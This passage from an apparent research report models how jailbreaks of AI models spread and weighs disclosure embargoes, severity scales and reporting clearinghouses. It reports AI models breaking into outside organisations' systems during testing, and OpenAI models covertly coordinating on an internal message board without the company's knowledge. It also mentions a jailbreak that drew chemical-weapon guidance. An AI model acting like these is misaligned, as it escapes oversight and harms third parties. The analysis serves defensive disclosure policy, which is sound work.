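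The disclosures did influence one another, so fitting a Hawkes model to their publication dates might well show self-excitation among the reports, but that would not show that one break-in led to another.

Several of the break-ins also shared a cause. The testing company Irregular ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Its spokesperson said Meta's incident involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed.

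Journalists found some cases by looking for them. Fortune (2026) reports that Google confirmed its incident after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, and that Meta confirmed its own after The Information broke the story. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing. The date of Meta's disclosure is uncertain, since Ortutay gives 5 August and Fortune gives Thursday, which was the 6th.

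Some of the incidents would probably never have entered any database without these searches. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI researchers found that, before the Hugging Face breach, the models involved had used an internal message board to communicate and help one another without the company's knowledge. This resembles contagion between AI agents, but it happened inside OpenAI's systems, before there was any publicity.

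### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database dates each incident separately from the articles about it, which helps when the articles say when the event took place. Booth (2026), in TIME, describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. The spread of AI could explain that growth, as could greater interest among journalists or volunteers.

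*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the OECD's monitor, which relies on software instead of volunteers. An outside service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then look for AI incidents, in which AI contributed to actual harm, and AI hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Individual articles also get labels, and the monitor classifies each event by the most common one.

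The definition of an incident includes malfunctions as well as deliberate use, so the totals mix misuse with accidents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, presents its results as patterns in coverage because the monitor relies on the news. It divides the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the total. The share for cyberattacks could rise because there were more attacks or because journalists lost interest in another theme.

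Entry dates tend to follow the news coverage. The OECD entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is dated 23 January, two weeks after the period it describes ended. A weekly count of entries would include those 3 million images as one incident in the wrong week.

To avoid duplicates, the software compares each new event's summary with the ten most similar existing entries and uses a language model to decide whether to combine them. This does not always work. The OECD has two entries for Meta's break-in, both dated 6 August. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to another company's systems and classifies the harm as economic. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred and classifies the harm as reputational.

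Late articles cause a more systematic error. The monitor adds articles to an entry for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate entry. Suppose one entry in five is followed by a late article that becomes a new entry, and that these new entries lead to others at the same rate. Fitting a Hawkes model would then give a branching ratio of 0.2 and a delay of at least four days, even without any imitation. That would look much like the contagion that Towers and colleagues reported for mass killings.

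### A forecast from the OECD's data

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* used the monitor's data from January 2018 to October 2024. The number of incidents and hazards rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023, and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper projected the series to 2030 by exponential smoothing, which extends past values and gives recent ones the most weight. It projected more than 2,500 a month in the worst case, around 1,000 in the average case, and fewer than the current level in the best case, which assumes strong regulation.

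The scenarios differ in how well regulation works, not in how much people imitate one another. Exponential smoothing would project the same growth whatever caused the past increase.

Later data are a poor check on the forecast because the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024, just after the series ends. The current volume is also unclear because the OECD's description of its method gives an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or about 300 and 900 a month. The higher figure would already be close to the average case for 2030.

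The same researchers simulated how a regulator might handle incoming reports, assuming that reports arrive independently at a rate of 42 a month. The disclosures after Hugging Face show how that assumption can fail. If reports are independent, the monthly total has a standard deviation of about 6.5. If the average stayed at 42 but each report directly triggered an average of 0.5 more (a branching ratio of 0.5), and those arrived quickly, the standard deviation would be about 13. A regulator with just enough staff for the smaller variation would fall behind much more often.

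The study also used Shen and colleagues' data to project how many jailbreak prompts there would have been if their earlier growth had continued after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023. The actual number fell, and the researchers treated the difference as the effect of the update. That is plausible, but part of the decline might have happened anyway if the people most interested in sharing jailbreaks had already done so.

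### What a year of weekly counts can show

Suppose a researcher removes the duplicates, corrects the dates and ends up with 52 weekly counts of jailbreaks, averaging ten a week. If jailbreaks follow a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance divided by the mean should be about 1, with a standard error of √(2/51), or about 0.2. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects that process when the ratio exceeds

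1 + 1.645 × √(2/51) ≈ 1.33

A more exact calculation gives 1.35. Hardiman and Bouchaud's shortcut turns 1.33 into a branching ratio:

n ≈ 1 − √(1/1.33) ≈ 0.13

One year of data is enough to detect fairly weak clustering. If most triggered jailbreaks come in the same week as the original, the test would detect a true branching ratio of 0.13 a little less than half the time, a ratio of 0.2 about 75% of the time, and a ratio of 0.3 about 97% of the time.

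But rejecting a constant rate doesn't mean that there was imitation. Each process in this table produces a variance of about 1.4 times the mean:

| Cause | Example with ten recorded jailbreaks a week on average |
|---|---|
| Imitation | A branching ratio of 0.15 |
| Model releases | An average of 12 in half of the weeks and 8 in the rest |
| Gradual growth | A steady rise from 6.5 a week to 13.5 over the year |
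| Duplicate records | The archive lists one jailbreak in four twice in the same week |

These effects are all modest, and real data could easily contain several at once. In particular, the number of people using AI models can grow a lot in a year, which would make some growth in jailbreaks likely without any change in behaviour.

Ten years of weekly counts would lower the threshold to about 1.10, which corresponds to a branching ratio of 0.05. The researcher could then detect very weak clustering but would still need other information to explain it. The ladder of models described earlier therefore adds releases and other known causes before self-excitation.

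### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful information would come from AI providers' logs of attempts. For each attempt, researchers would want the time, a pseudonym for the account, the versions of the model and its filters, whether the attempt succeeded, and a fingerprint of the text that identifies close copies. They would also need the number of active users, to tell whether a rise in attempts came from more attempts per user or only from more users.

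With such logs, an analyst could tell a rise in attempts from a weaker filter that let more of them through. The analyst could also count newcomers separately from habitual jailbreakers, and check whether attempts began to resemble a published prompt before or after its publication.

Conversations with AI models can be very private, so companies are unlikely to publish these logs, and probably shouldn't. They could analyze the logs themselves and release the results, or let outside researchers work on their premises. Either way, the logs have to be kept long enough to study. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks. If it deletes the data when that period ends, the logs from the first launch would have been deleted by about 12 July, days after the new claim.

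Social networks have the complementary information about who saw what. X could check whether people who had seen a public request to Grok were more likely to make one than similar users who had not. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in Tensor Trust. The result could be biased because X's software shows users posts it predicts they will like, so the people who saw such requests may already have been more interested in them. Cases where a technical fault or a random test determined what people saw would give better evidence.

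Incident databases could improve without private data. They could record separate dates for when an event happened, when somebody discovered it, when the developer learned of it and when the public did. They could also label cases that share an author, campaign or method, so that an analyst would not count Trim's guide and product as the work of two people. Developers could add the dates when they changed a filter and when they received private reports through the channels they set up after the Fable 5 episode.

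The Fable 5 suspension would be a good first case to study with providers' logs. For more than two weeks, a jailbreak was in the news and its target was unavailable, while other Claude models stayed online. If the news spread the idea of jailbreaking, more people with no earlier attempts should have tried to jailbreak those models after 12 June. Some people who had been trying to break Fable 5 would also have moved to the other models, but Anthropic could identify them by their accounts. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which would make that model less suitable for this test.

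## What the model implies for the timing of disclosure

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide when to publish it without waiting for a study of AI providers' logs. Nobody has estimated a branching ratio for jailbreaks, so the Hawkes model can't be used to calculate a disclosure deadline. It can show how the best deadline depends on how strong imitation is, how soon other people would find the same flaw, and how quickly the developer can fix it.

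### Follow-on jailbreaks before a fix

Suppose a researcher publishes a working jailbreak on day 0 and the developer blocks it D days later. Let m(t) be the extra rate of jailbreaks, t days after publication, that would not have happened without it. It starts at n · b, where n is the branching ratio and 1/b is the mean delay. It fades at the rate b, but each follow-on jailbreak adds another n · b, and these arrive at the rate m(t). On average, then,

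dm/dt = −b · m + n · b · m = −b(1 − n) · m

which gives m(t) = n · b · exp(−b(1 − n)t). Adding up this rate from day 0 to day D gives the expected number of follow-on jailbreaks before the fix:

n/(1 − n) × (1 − exp(−b(1 − n)D))

If the fix never comes and n is below 1, the total is n/(1 − n), the mean cluster size not counting its founder.

If n were 0.8 and the mean delay ten days, both invented values, the formula would give 0.23 follow-on jailbreaks with a fix after 3 days, 1.8 after 30 days, 3.3 after 90 days and 4 with no fix. Direct imitations come ten days after the original on average, but the average follow-on jailbreak comes 50 days after publication because many are imitations of imitations. A fix after 30 days would therefore still prevent more than half of the follow-on jailbreaks.

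The next table keeps the ten-day delay and changes the branching ratio.

| Branching ratio | Fix after 3 days | Fix after 30 days | Fix after 90 days | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 4.9 | 30 | No limit |

The true n for jailbreaks could be inside or outside this range, but not knowing it matters much less when fixes are quick. From the top row to the bottom, the expected number grows about sevenfold if the fix takes 3 days and about 120-fold if it takes 90 days.

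The formula treats the publication as one ordinary event. If a jailbreak on the evening news has ten times the direct effect of one on a forum, every number in the table is ten times as large. The formula also counts only successful jailbreaks, so it leaves out failed attempts with a blocked prompt, which may continue for weeks.

### The cost of waiting

If the finder keeps the jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, the expected number of follow-on jailbreaks of that model is zero. But other people may find it in the meantime. If they do so at a rate of 1% a day, the chance that somebody has found it by day D is 1 − exp(−0.01 × D), which is 26% after 30 days and 59% after 90.

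The 1% is invented too, and the real rate must differ a lot between models, as the cost of breaking them did in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, report that combining simple, public techniques yielded tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. When working jailbreaks are that plentiful, keeping one secret protects hardly anybody, since an attacker can find another. Secrecy is more useful for a well-defended model, because an attacker who doesn't hear about one jailbreak may have no other.

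If one in ten people who find a jailbreak misuse it, a 1% daily chance of rediscovery means a 0.1% daily chance of hostile rediscovery. Let r be the daily chance of hostile rediscovery, and f the daily chance that the developer fixes the jailbreak while it is still secret. Let K be the number of harmful uses that would follow publication, taken from the formula above, and H the number that would follow if a hostile person found the jailbreak first. H could well be larger than K, because the developer is under more pressure to fix a jailbreak quickly when it is public than when it is being misused in secret.

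Waiting one more day brings a chance f of avoiding K harmful uses altogether. It also brings a chance r of suffering H of them instead of K. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if

f · K > r · (H − K)

If these four numbers never change, the choice between publishing and waiting has the same answer every day. The finder should either publish at once or wait for the fix, however long it takes, and a deadline in between is never the best choice. This conflicts with the usual practice for software flaws, which is to set a deadline.

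A deadline makes sense if the finder learns something by waiting. Suppose half of all developers work on a reported jailbreak and fix it after ten days on average, while the other half ignore the report. Suppose also that any developer fixes a jailbreak within three days once it is public. The chance that the developer is working on the problem starts at 50% but falls to about 8% after 25 days without a fix, which makes further waiting much less attractive.

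The best embargo in this example, with H equal to 2 and the same ten-day mean delay for imitation, is as follows.

| Branching ratio | Hostile rediscovery at 0.1% a day | At 0.3% a day | At 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 days | None | None |
| 0.5 | 19 days | 4 days | None |
| 0.8 | 25 days | 12 days | None |
| 1.2 | 31 days | 19 days | 2 days |

More imitation justifies a longer embargo, and faster rediscovery justifies a shorter one. The specific lengths mean little because all the inputs are invented. In particular, the zeros in the last column depend on the assumption that publicity produces a fix in three days. If the developer ignored the publicity as well, publishing would achieve nothing, and with n at 0.8 it would lead to four follow-on jailbreaks.

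The best embargo gets longer as fixes take longer, but only up to a point. With a branching ratio of 0.8 and hostile rediscovery at 0.1% a day, it is 11 days if a developer working on a fix needs three days on average, 25 days if the developer needs ten, and 37 days if the developer needs thirty. When fixes are slower, it takes longer for the lack of one to suggest that the developer isn't working on it. But at an average of 60 days the best embargo drops back to 11 days, and beyond about 66 days it is zero, because a fix is too unlikely to be worth waiting for.

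Deadlines may also make developers work faster, which would fit Arora and colleagues' finding that software makers patched sooner after disclosure. But a deadline is credible only if the finder publishes when it passes, even when publishing does more harm than waiting.

If each use of a jailbreak does ten times as much harm, K and H both grow tenfold, so severity cancels out of the rule and the best embargo stays the same. This holds only if the people who would find the jailbreak themselves are as dangerous as those who would copy it. A skilled hacking group probably does more damage per use than a casual imitator, which favours publishing early. When a jailbreak gives help with making weapons, the main worry may be the much larger number of people who could never have found it themselves, which favours waiting.

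The finder can also publish in stages, first announcing that a jailbreak exists and releasing the method later. The announcement puts some pressure on the developer, but imitators still have to find the method themselves. This lowers K while keeping some of the benefits of publicity. How much it lowers K depends on whether the idea or the prompt spreads, which nobody has measured.

### What counts as a fix

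D in the formula is the day the jailbreak stops working, but a jailbreak does not always stop working on a single day. For example, the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but not all. The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. When it blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

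That fix took less than three weeks, with the model offline. Reducing false alarms can take just as long. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules for the biology classifier, consulting experts and retraining it, and then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. A developer can probably fix a jailbreak sooner if it accepts refusing more harmless requests for a while.

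A filter that blocks only half of the copies can still prevent most of the remaining jailbreaks. In the example with a branching ratio of 0.8, about 2.2 of the four expected follow-on jailbreaks would come after day 30 if nobody fixed anything. If the developer introduces such a filter on day 30, and blocked attempts inspire nobody, that number falls to about 0.37, a reduction of more than 80%.

Developers and some of their critics disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has argued that jailbreaks are a poor fit for disclosure programmes because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right about different jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental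 capability and will take a long time to patch. An embargo that lasts until such a jailbreak is fixed could be very long.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a fix by one company may not prevent imitation. Suppose a jailbreak works equally well on three developers' models, and the finder publishes as soon as the first developer has fixed it. If imitators choose a model at random and give up when it refuses, the effective branching ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53, and the expected number of follow-on jailbreaks falls from four to about 1.1. If they move on to the other two models instead, the expected number stays at four. The embargo should therefore normally last until every affected developer has been told and has had time to respond.

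For open-weight models, which anyone can download, there may never be a complete fix, because nobody can recall the old copies. Safety also depends partly on whoever runs the model. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) quotes Meta's view that developers using its Llama models are "in the driver seat" on tailoring safety. It also found that models whose makers emphasized capabilities, such as Llama, were much worse at resisting attacks spread over several messages than single-message attacks. An embargo can give the companies that run such models time to add their own filters, but extending it beyond that gains little.

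### Deadlines for software flaws

Anthropic has published timetables for a related problem, flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with shorter ones:

| Situation | Target |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | 30 days, or when a patch is released if that is sooner |
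| Any other flaw | 45 days, or when a patch is released if that is sooner |
| Maintainer close to a fix | Up to 14 more days on request |
| Attackers already exploiting the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| Full technical details | Generally 30 days after the patch |

The policy covers open-source software, as well as closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to examine. It does not cover jailbreaks, and a separate policy governs reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic.

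Many of Anthropic's rules fit the trade-off above. If the chance of rediscovery is 1% a day, it reaches 59% by the old deadline, compared with 36% in 45 days and 26% in 30. AI makes flaws easier to find, for attackers as well as for Anthropic, so the real daily rate has probably risen. The seven-day target covers flaws that attackers have already found, where secrecy is much less useful. If the person or team maintaining the software has not replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, much as the finder in the example loses confidence in a developer who doesn't reply.

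The shorter deadlines can put users at risk if maintainers can't keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, so the share patched should eventually be higher. Still, a project with dozens of unpatched flaws may not be able to fix them in 30 days, and publishing them before they are fixed would expose its users. Under its policy, Anthropic tries to avoid this by pacing its reports to what each project can handle, except when attackers are already using the flaw.

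The 30-day wait before full details gives users time to install the patch, so it would make less sense for a jailbreak of a hosted model, where users have nothing to install. Outsiders also can't find the flaw by comparing the old and new filters, the way attackers compare patched and unpatched software. The better reason to delay the details of a jailbreak is that it may still work on another developer's model.

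Embargoes can be unfair to people outside them. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic at first required the organizations testing its Mythos model to keep their discoveries confidential. It let them share findings responsibly after critics said smaller organizations were left exposed. A jailbreak embargo could also leave a smaller developer exposed if the largest AI companies shared the jailbreak among themselves and the smaller developer learned of it from the news.

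Other institutions are trying to speed up the handling of software flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that European Union rules require manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, starting on 11 September 2026. It also reports that the Linux Foundation launched Akrites in June with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Akrites gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a standard disclosure process.

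### How severity scales treat spread

A developer facing several jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first. The proposed severity scales could help, and they differ in how they treat spread.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up a jailbreak's scores on four axes: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The last axis, discoverability, gets the full score if the jailbreak is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero if finding the jailbreak takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

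Discoverability therefore combines two of the quantities in the trade-off, whether the jailbreak has spread and how soon others would find it. It would be useful to score them separately, because a developer still has time to fix a secret jailbreak before anyone else uses it, even if it is easy to find, but no longer has that chance once the jailbreak is public. Under Anthropic's draft, both could get the full score, or the secret one could get zero because its finder is trustworthy. A developer that ranks its work by total score might then leave a confidential report near the bottom of the list until somebody else finds the jailbreak.

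The draft does handle one aspect of timing well, since its ratings depend on what other tools can do at the time. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, reviewers stop there and rate it CJS-0, however famous it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw, so an embargo on it would protect nobody.

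The diffusion axis of CNAS's proposed scale is more directly about spread. It runs from a jailbreak known to one sophisticated team to a prompt published openly. It describes how far a jailbreak has spread, but not how fast it is spreading. A prompt known to 50 people in a secretive group would be at the same point as one known to 50 people who are all about to post it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its scale in November 2026. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. None of the three criteria Ferreira lists explicitly covers how widely a jailbreak is known, but one is ease of deployment, and a jailbreak that is easy to deploy has more potential imitators.

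Software security has a separate tool for predicting attacks, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists it among the systems the AI field could learn from. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be more useful than a severity score for setting an embargo, because it would estimate something close to K. But building one would require data from companies' private logs.

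### The case against secrecy

An embargo works only if the finder can report the jailbreak to the developer. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 27% of AI vendors' disclosure policies accept jailbreaks. It classed 44% of vendors as silent because their policies do not discuss AI.

Large developers can be hard to reach too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools and found a thumbs-down button and a legal form, neither of which had a place to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

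When a developer doesn't respond, f is close to zero and waiting has no benefit in the model. But this only weakly supports publishing a prompt that helps people make chemical weapons, since the developer might not respond to publicity either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has patched it.

Their main complaint is about non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign an NDA. Anthropic's NDA forbids them to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. This amounts to an embargo with no end date, so the developer doesn't face the pressure of a deadline. The NDAs also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the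 same weakness.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, although it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension. They may be right, but another possible reason is that details of a cyber jailbreak can help the many people who defend computer systems, while hardly anyone could use details of a chemical weapons jailbreak for defence.

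They also suspect that developers have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a record of a known risk could help someone sue them. This remains a guess, since an unanswered email could just as easily mean that nobody checks the inbox. They warn, more plausibly, that a finder who dislikes the terms can post the jailbreak on X, as many already do, or sell it. Strict secrecy rules may therefore cause some of the early publication they are meant to prevent.

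Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This seems better than a permanent NDA or full publication because the general description lets the public judge the developer while the prompt, the easiest thing to copy, stays private.

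### Clearinghouses

A finder who has to contact every affected developer separately may reach only some of them, so several groups have proposed a central clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports and pass them on. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (Myers, 2025) described talks about piloting a Disclosure Coordination Center. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended that reports include how often a prompt produces the bad output, partly to help identify flaws that transfer between models.

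The version Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also grade each report, notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited embargo. They base it on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. CNAS would give a similar job to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and authorize its publication. An independent centre seems safer for publication decisions, since a government that uses hacking tools may want to keep some jailbreaks secret.

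Part of such a system now exists. FLARE-AI, which researchers released on 1 July 2026, lets anyone send a single report of a flaw in a general-purpose AI system to everyone who needs it. Its developers audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that reporters often don't know where to send a flaw and that recipients rarely pass it on (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Reports can also go to the CERT Coordination Center, where experts review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). But FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its release. It delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

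The leading companies also have a private information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, dated March 2025 on the Forum's *Publications* page. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to reveal how much they use the agreement.

Sharing a jailbreak more widely also makes leaks more likely. If a clearinghouse sends a report to 20 organizations, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. It may be better to tell most recipients which weakness to test for and give the full prompt only to the developers who need it.

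A clearinghouse could also measure some of the unknown numbers in this section, such as how long each developer takes to respond and how often a second person independently reports a jailbreak already under embargo. If 26 of 100 embargoed jailbreaks were reported again within 30 days, the rediscovery rate would be about 1% a day. This count would miss people who find a jailbreak and don't report it, who are the biggest concern during an embargo, but it would be a much better starting point than an invented figure.

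### Announcing a jailbreak without publishing it

In July 2026 Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. If the claim was true, withholding the prompt kept people from copying it, but they could still look for their own. Finding one is much harder for most people than pasting in a prompt, so the announcement probably carried less risk than publication would have.

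Withholding a jailbreak normally means giving up some of the credit, because other people can't check the claim. Anthropic partly solves this problem for the software flaws it lists by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a flaw's details, before revealing the flaw. Nobody can practically recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can check that they match. A jailbreaker could publish a hash of a prompt and later prove that they had the prompt by that date. The hash would not prove that the prompt worked, so a trusted tester would still have to try it.

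## Evidence on news coverage, and norms for reporting AI flaws

Even if a jailbreaker withholds the prompt, journalists have to decide whether to cover the announcement and how much to explain. Nobody seems to have measured how news stories affect jailbreaking. The best evidence that coverage changes behaviour comes from research on suicide, where there are enough cases to detect modest effects.

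### Suicide reporting

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news reports. It found 31 suitable studies and based its main estimates on the 20 with a lower risk of bias.

| Coverage | Studies | Change in suicides (95% interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
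| A celebrity's suicide, effect on all suicides | 14 | +13% (8% to 18%) | 28 days |
| A celebrity's suicide with the method reported, effect on suicides by that method | 11 | +30% (18% to 44%) | 28 days |
| One more article about suicide of any kind, effect on all suicides | 5 | +0.2% (−0.3% to +0.8%) | 1 day |

The first two rows suggest that people were not merely switching methods, since that would have increased suicides by the reported method without changing the total. The reported method also doesn't easily account for the whole increase, because it would have to make up about 43% of all suicides for a 30% rise in that method to raise the total by 13%. This is only a rough check, since the two estimates come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that coverage can spread both the idea of suicide and the method.

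The third row is much weaker evidence that ordinary coverage is harmless. It gives the effect of a single article, but a big story produces many. If the effects multiply, 20 extra articles could mean anything from a 6% fall to a 17% rise. These studies also grouped detailed accounts of deaths with stories about people who recovered from a crisis, and the recovery stories may prevent suicides.

All the studies were observational, so something other than news coverage could have raised suicides in the same weeks. It seems unlikely, though, that this happened after many celebrities' deaths in several countries. A bigger concern is that researchers may not have published studies that found no increase. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs of this for the 13% estimate, but not for the 30% one. Three of the 14 studies were about the same actor, and leaving out two of them lowered the estimate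 from 13% to 10%.

The effect can be fast. In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) found that suicides in South Korea rose by an average of 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide.

The meta-analysis left out studies of suicide methods that were new when the media reported them, though such methods are the closest parallel to a new jailbreak. *News for life* cites interviews with survivors of one such method, nearly all of whom had learned about it from the news. The interviews are good evidence that coverage spread the method, but they can't show how many of the survivors would otherwise have attempted suicide in another way.

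### The Vienna subway

Suicides on the Vienna subway rose sharply from 1984 to mid-1987, while newspapers covered them sensationally. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote guidelines and persuaded the media to stop reporting individual cases. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting. The Viennese Experience 1980-1996* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck) also counts attempts and reports a drop of more than 80%. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review of prevention measures, gives the numbers as 19 in the first half of 1987 and 3 in the second.

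If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of three or fewer of the 22 events falling in the second half would be less than one in 2,000. But that calculation assumes the date of the change had nothing to do with the numbers, and the association acted because there had been so many suicides. An unusually bad period often gives way to a better one without any intervention, and a self-exciting process would also produce bursts that die out by themselves. The five years of low numbers make a passing burst a less convincing explanation, but they don't rule out some other lasting change in 1987.

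The evidence on how newspaper coverage changed is weaker than the evidence on suicides. Arendt and colleagues point out that nobody systematically analyzed the change in coverage, so the account of it relies on the researchers' impressions. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* also notes that the 1994 study found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports, which weakens the case that individual stories triggered them. Vienna is also a single case, and a 2013 review, *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, found no other test of reporting guidelines at a particular site.

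Still, Vienna is a useful example because everyone there already knew about the subway. If the coverage did cause suicides, it did so without teaching anyone a skill. Leaving out the technical details of a jailbreak may therefore not prevent all imitation.

### Disasters and mass shootings

*The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (Jetter and Walker, 2018) studied 912 shootings in the United States between January 2013 and June 2016, each with at least four people shot. It measured the share of ABC's evening news devoted to shootings, and used worldwide deaths from wildfires and extreme temperatures to predict that share. These disasters provide a natural experiment because they take up news time for reasons unrelated to shootings.

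In an ordinary regression, coverage had almost no relationship with the number of mass shootings in the following week. When Jetter and Walker used only the variation in coverage that disaster deaths predicted, each extra percentage point of coverage led to 0.83 more mass shootings. Average coverage was 3.7%, so the news would account for about three mass shootings a week, or 55% of the total. They also checked shootings in the previous week, which coverage can't have caused, and found that the same variation did not predict them.

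The estimate is too large to believe. One percentage point of a half-hour programme is 18 seconds. On 2 December 2015, the day of a mass shooting in San Bernardino, shootings took up 96% of the programme. With that much coverage, the estimate would imply about 79 extra mass shootings in the following week, but the most on any single day of the study was six. The effect may level off as coverage increases, but then the estimate applies only to small changes in coverage and is little help in judging the effect of the biggest stories.

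The disaster data also look wrong. The paper's summary statistics imply an average of about 1,000 deaths a day from extreme temperatures and wildfires, or 1.2 million over the period, which is far too many. This would not affect the conclusion if only the units are wrong, but it might if the death counts themselves are.

Jetter and Walker's later journal version used different disasters, mainly earthquakes, in countries where many American emigrants live. According to *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022), an economics blog post about that version, the study covered 2006 to 2017 and again found a large effect, which faded after three to four weeks. Coverage did not increase murders in general. Mass shootings were also no rarer on days when other events, such as the Super Bowl, would predictably dominate the news. Jetter and Walker took this as evidence that shooters copy others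 rather than seek fame. That is possible, but a shooter who wants lasting notoriety may not care whether other events dominate the news that day.

Fox and colleagues modelled shootings and coverage together and found that coverage had little short-term effect. Their method is more vulnerable to hidden common causes, but their result is easier to reconcile with the other evidence. In their 2018 paper, Jetter and Walker used USA Today's list of mass killings and estimated that coverage explained 79% of them. Towers and colleagues had estimated from the earlier years of that list that previous killings triggered about 28%. Coverage probably has some effect on mass shootings, but the claim that it causes most of them is not credible.

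### Guidelines for journalists, and whether they work

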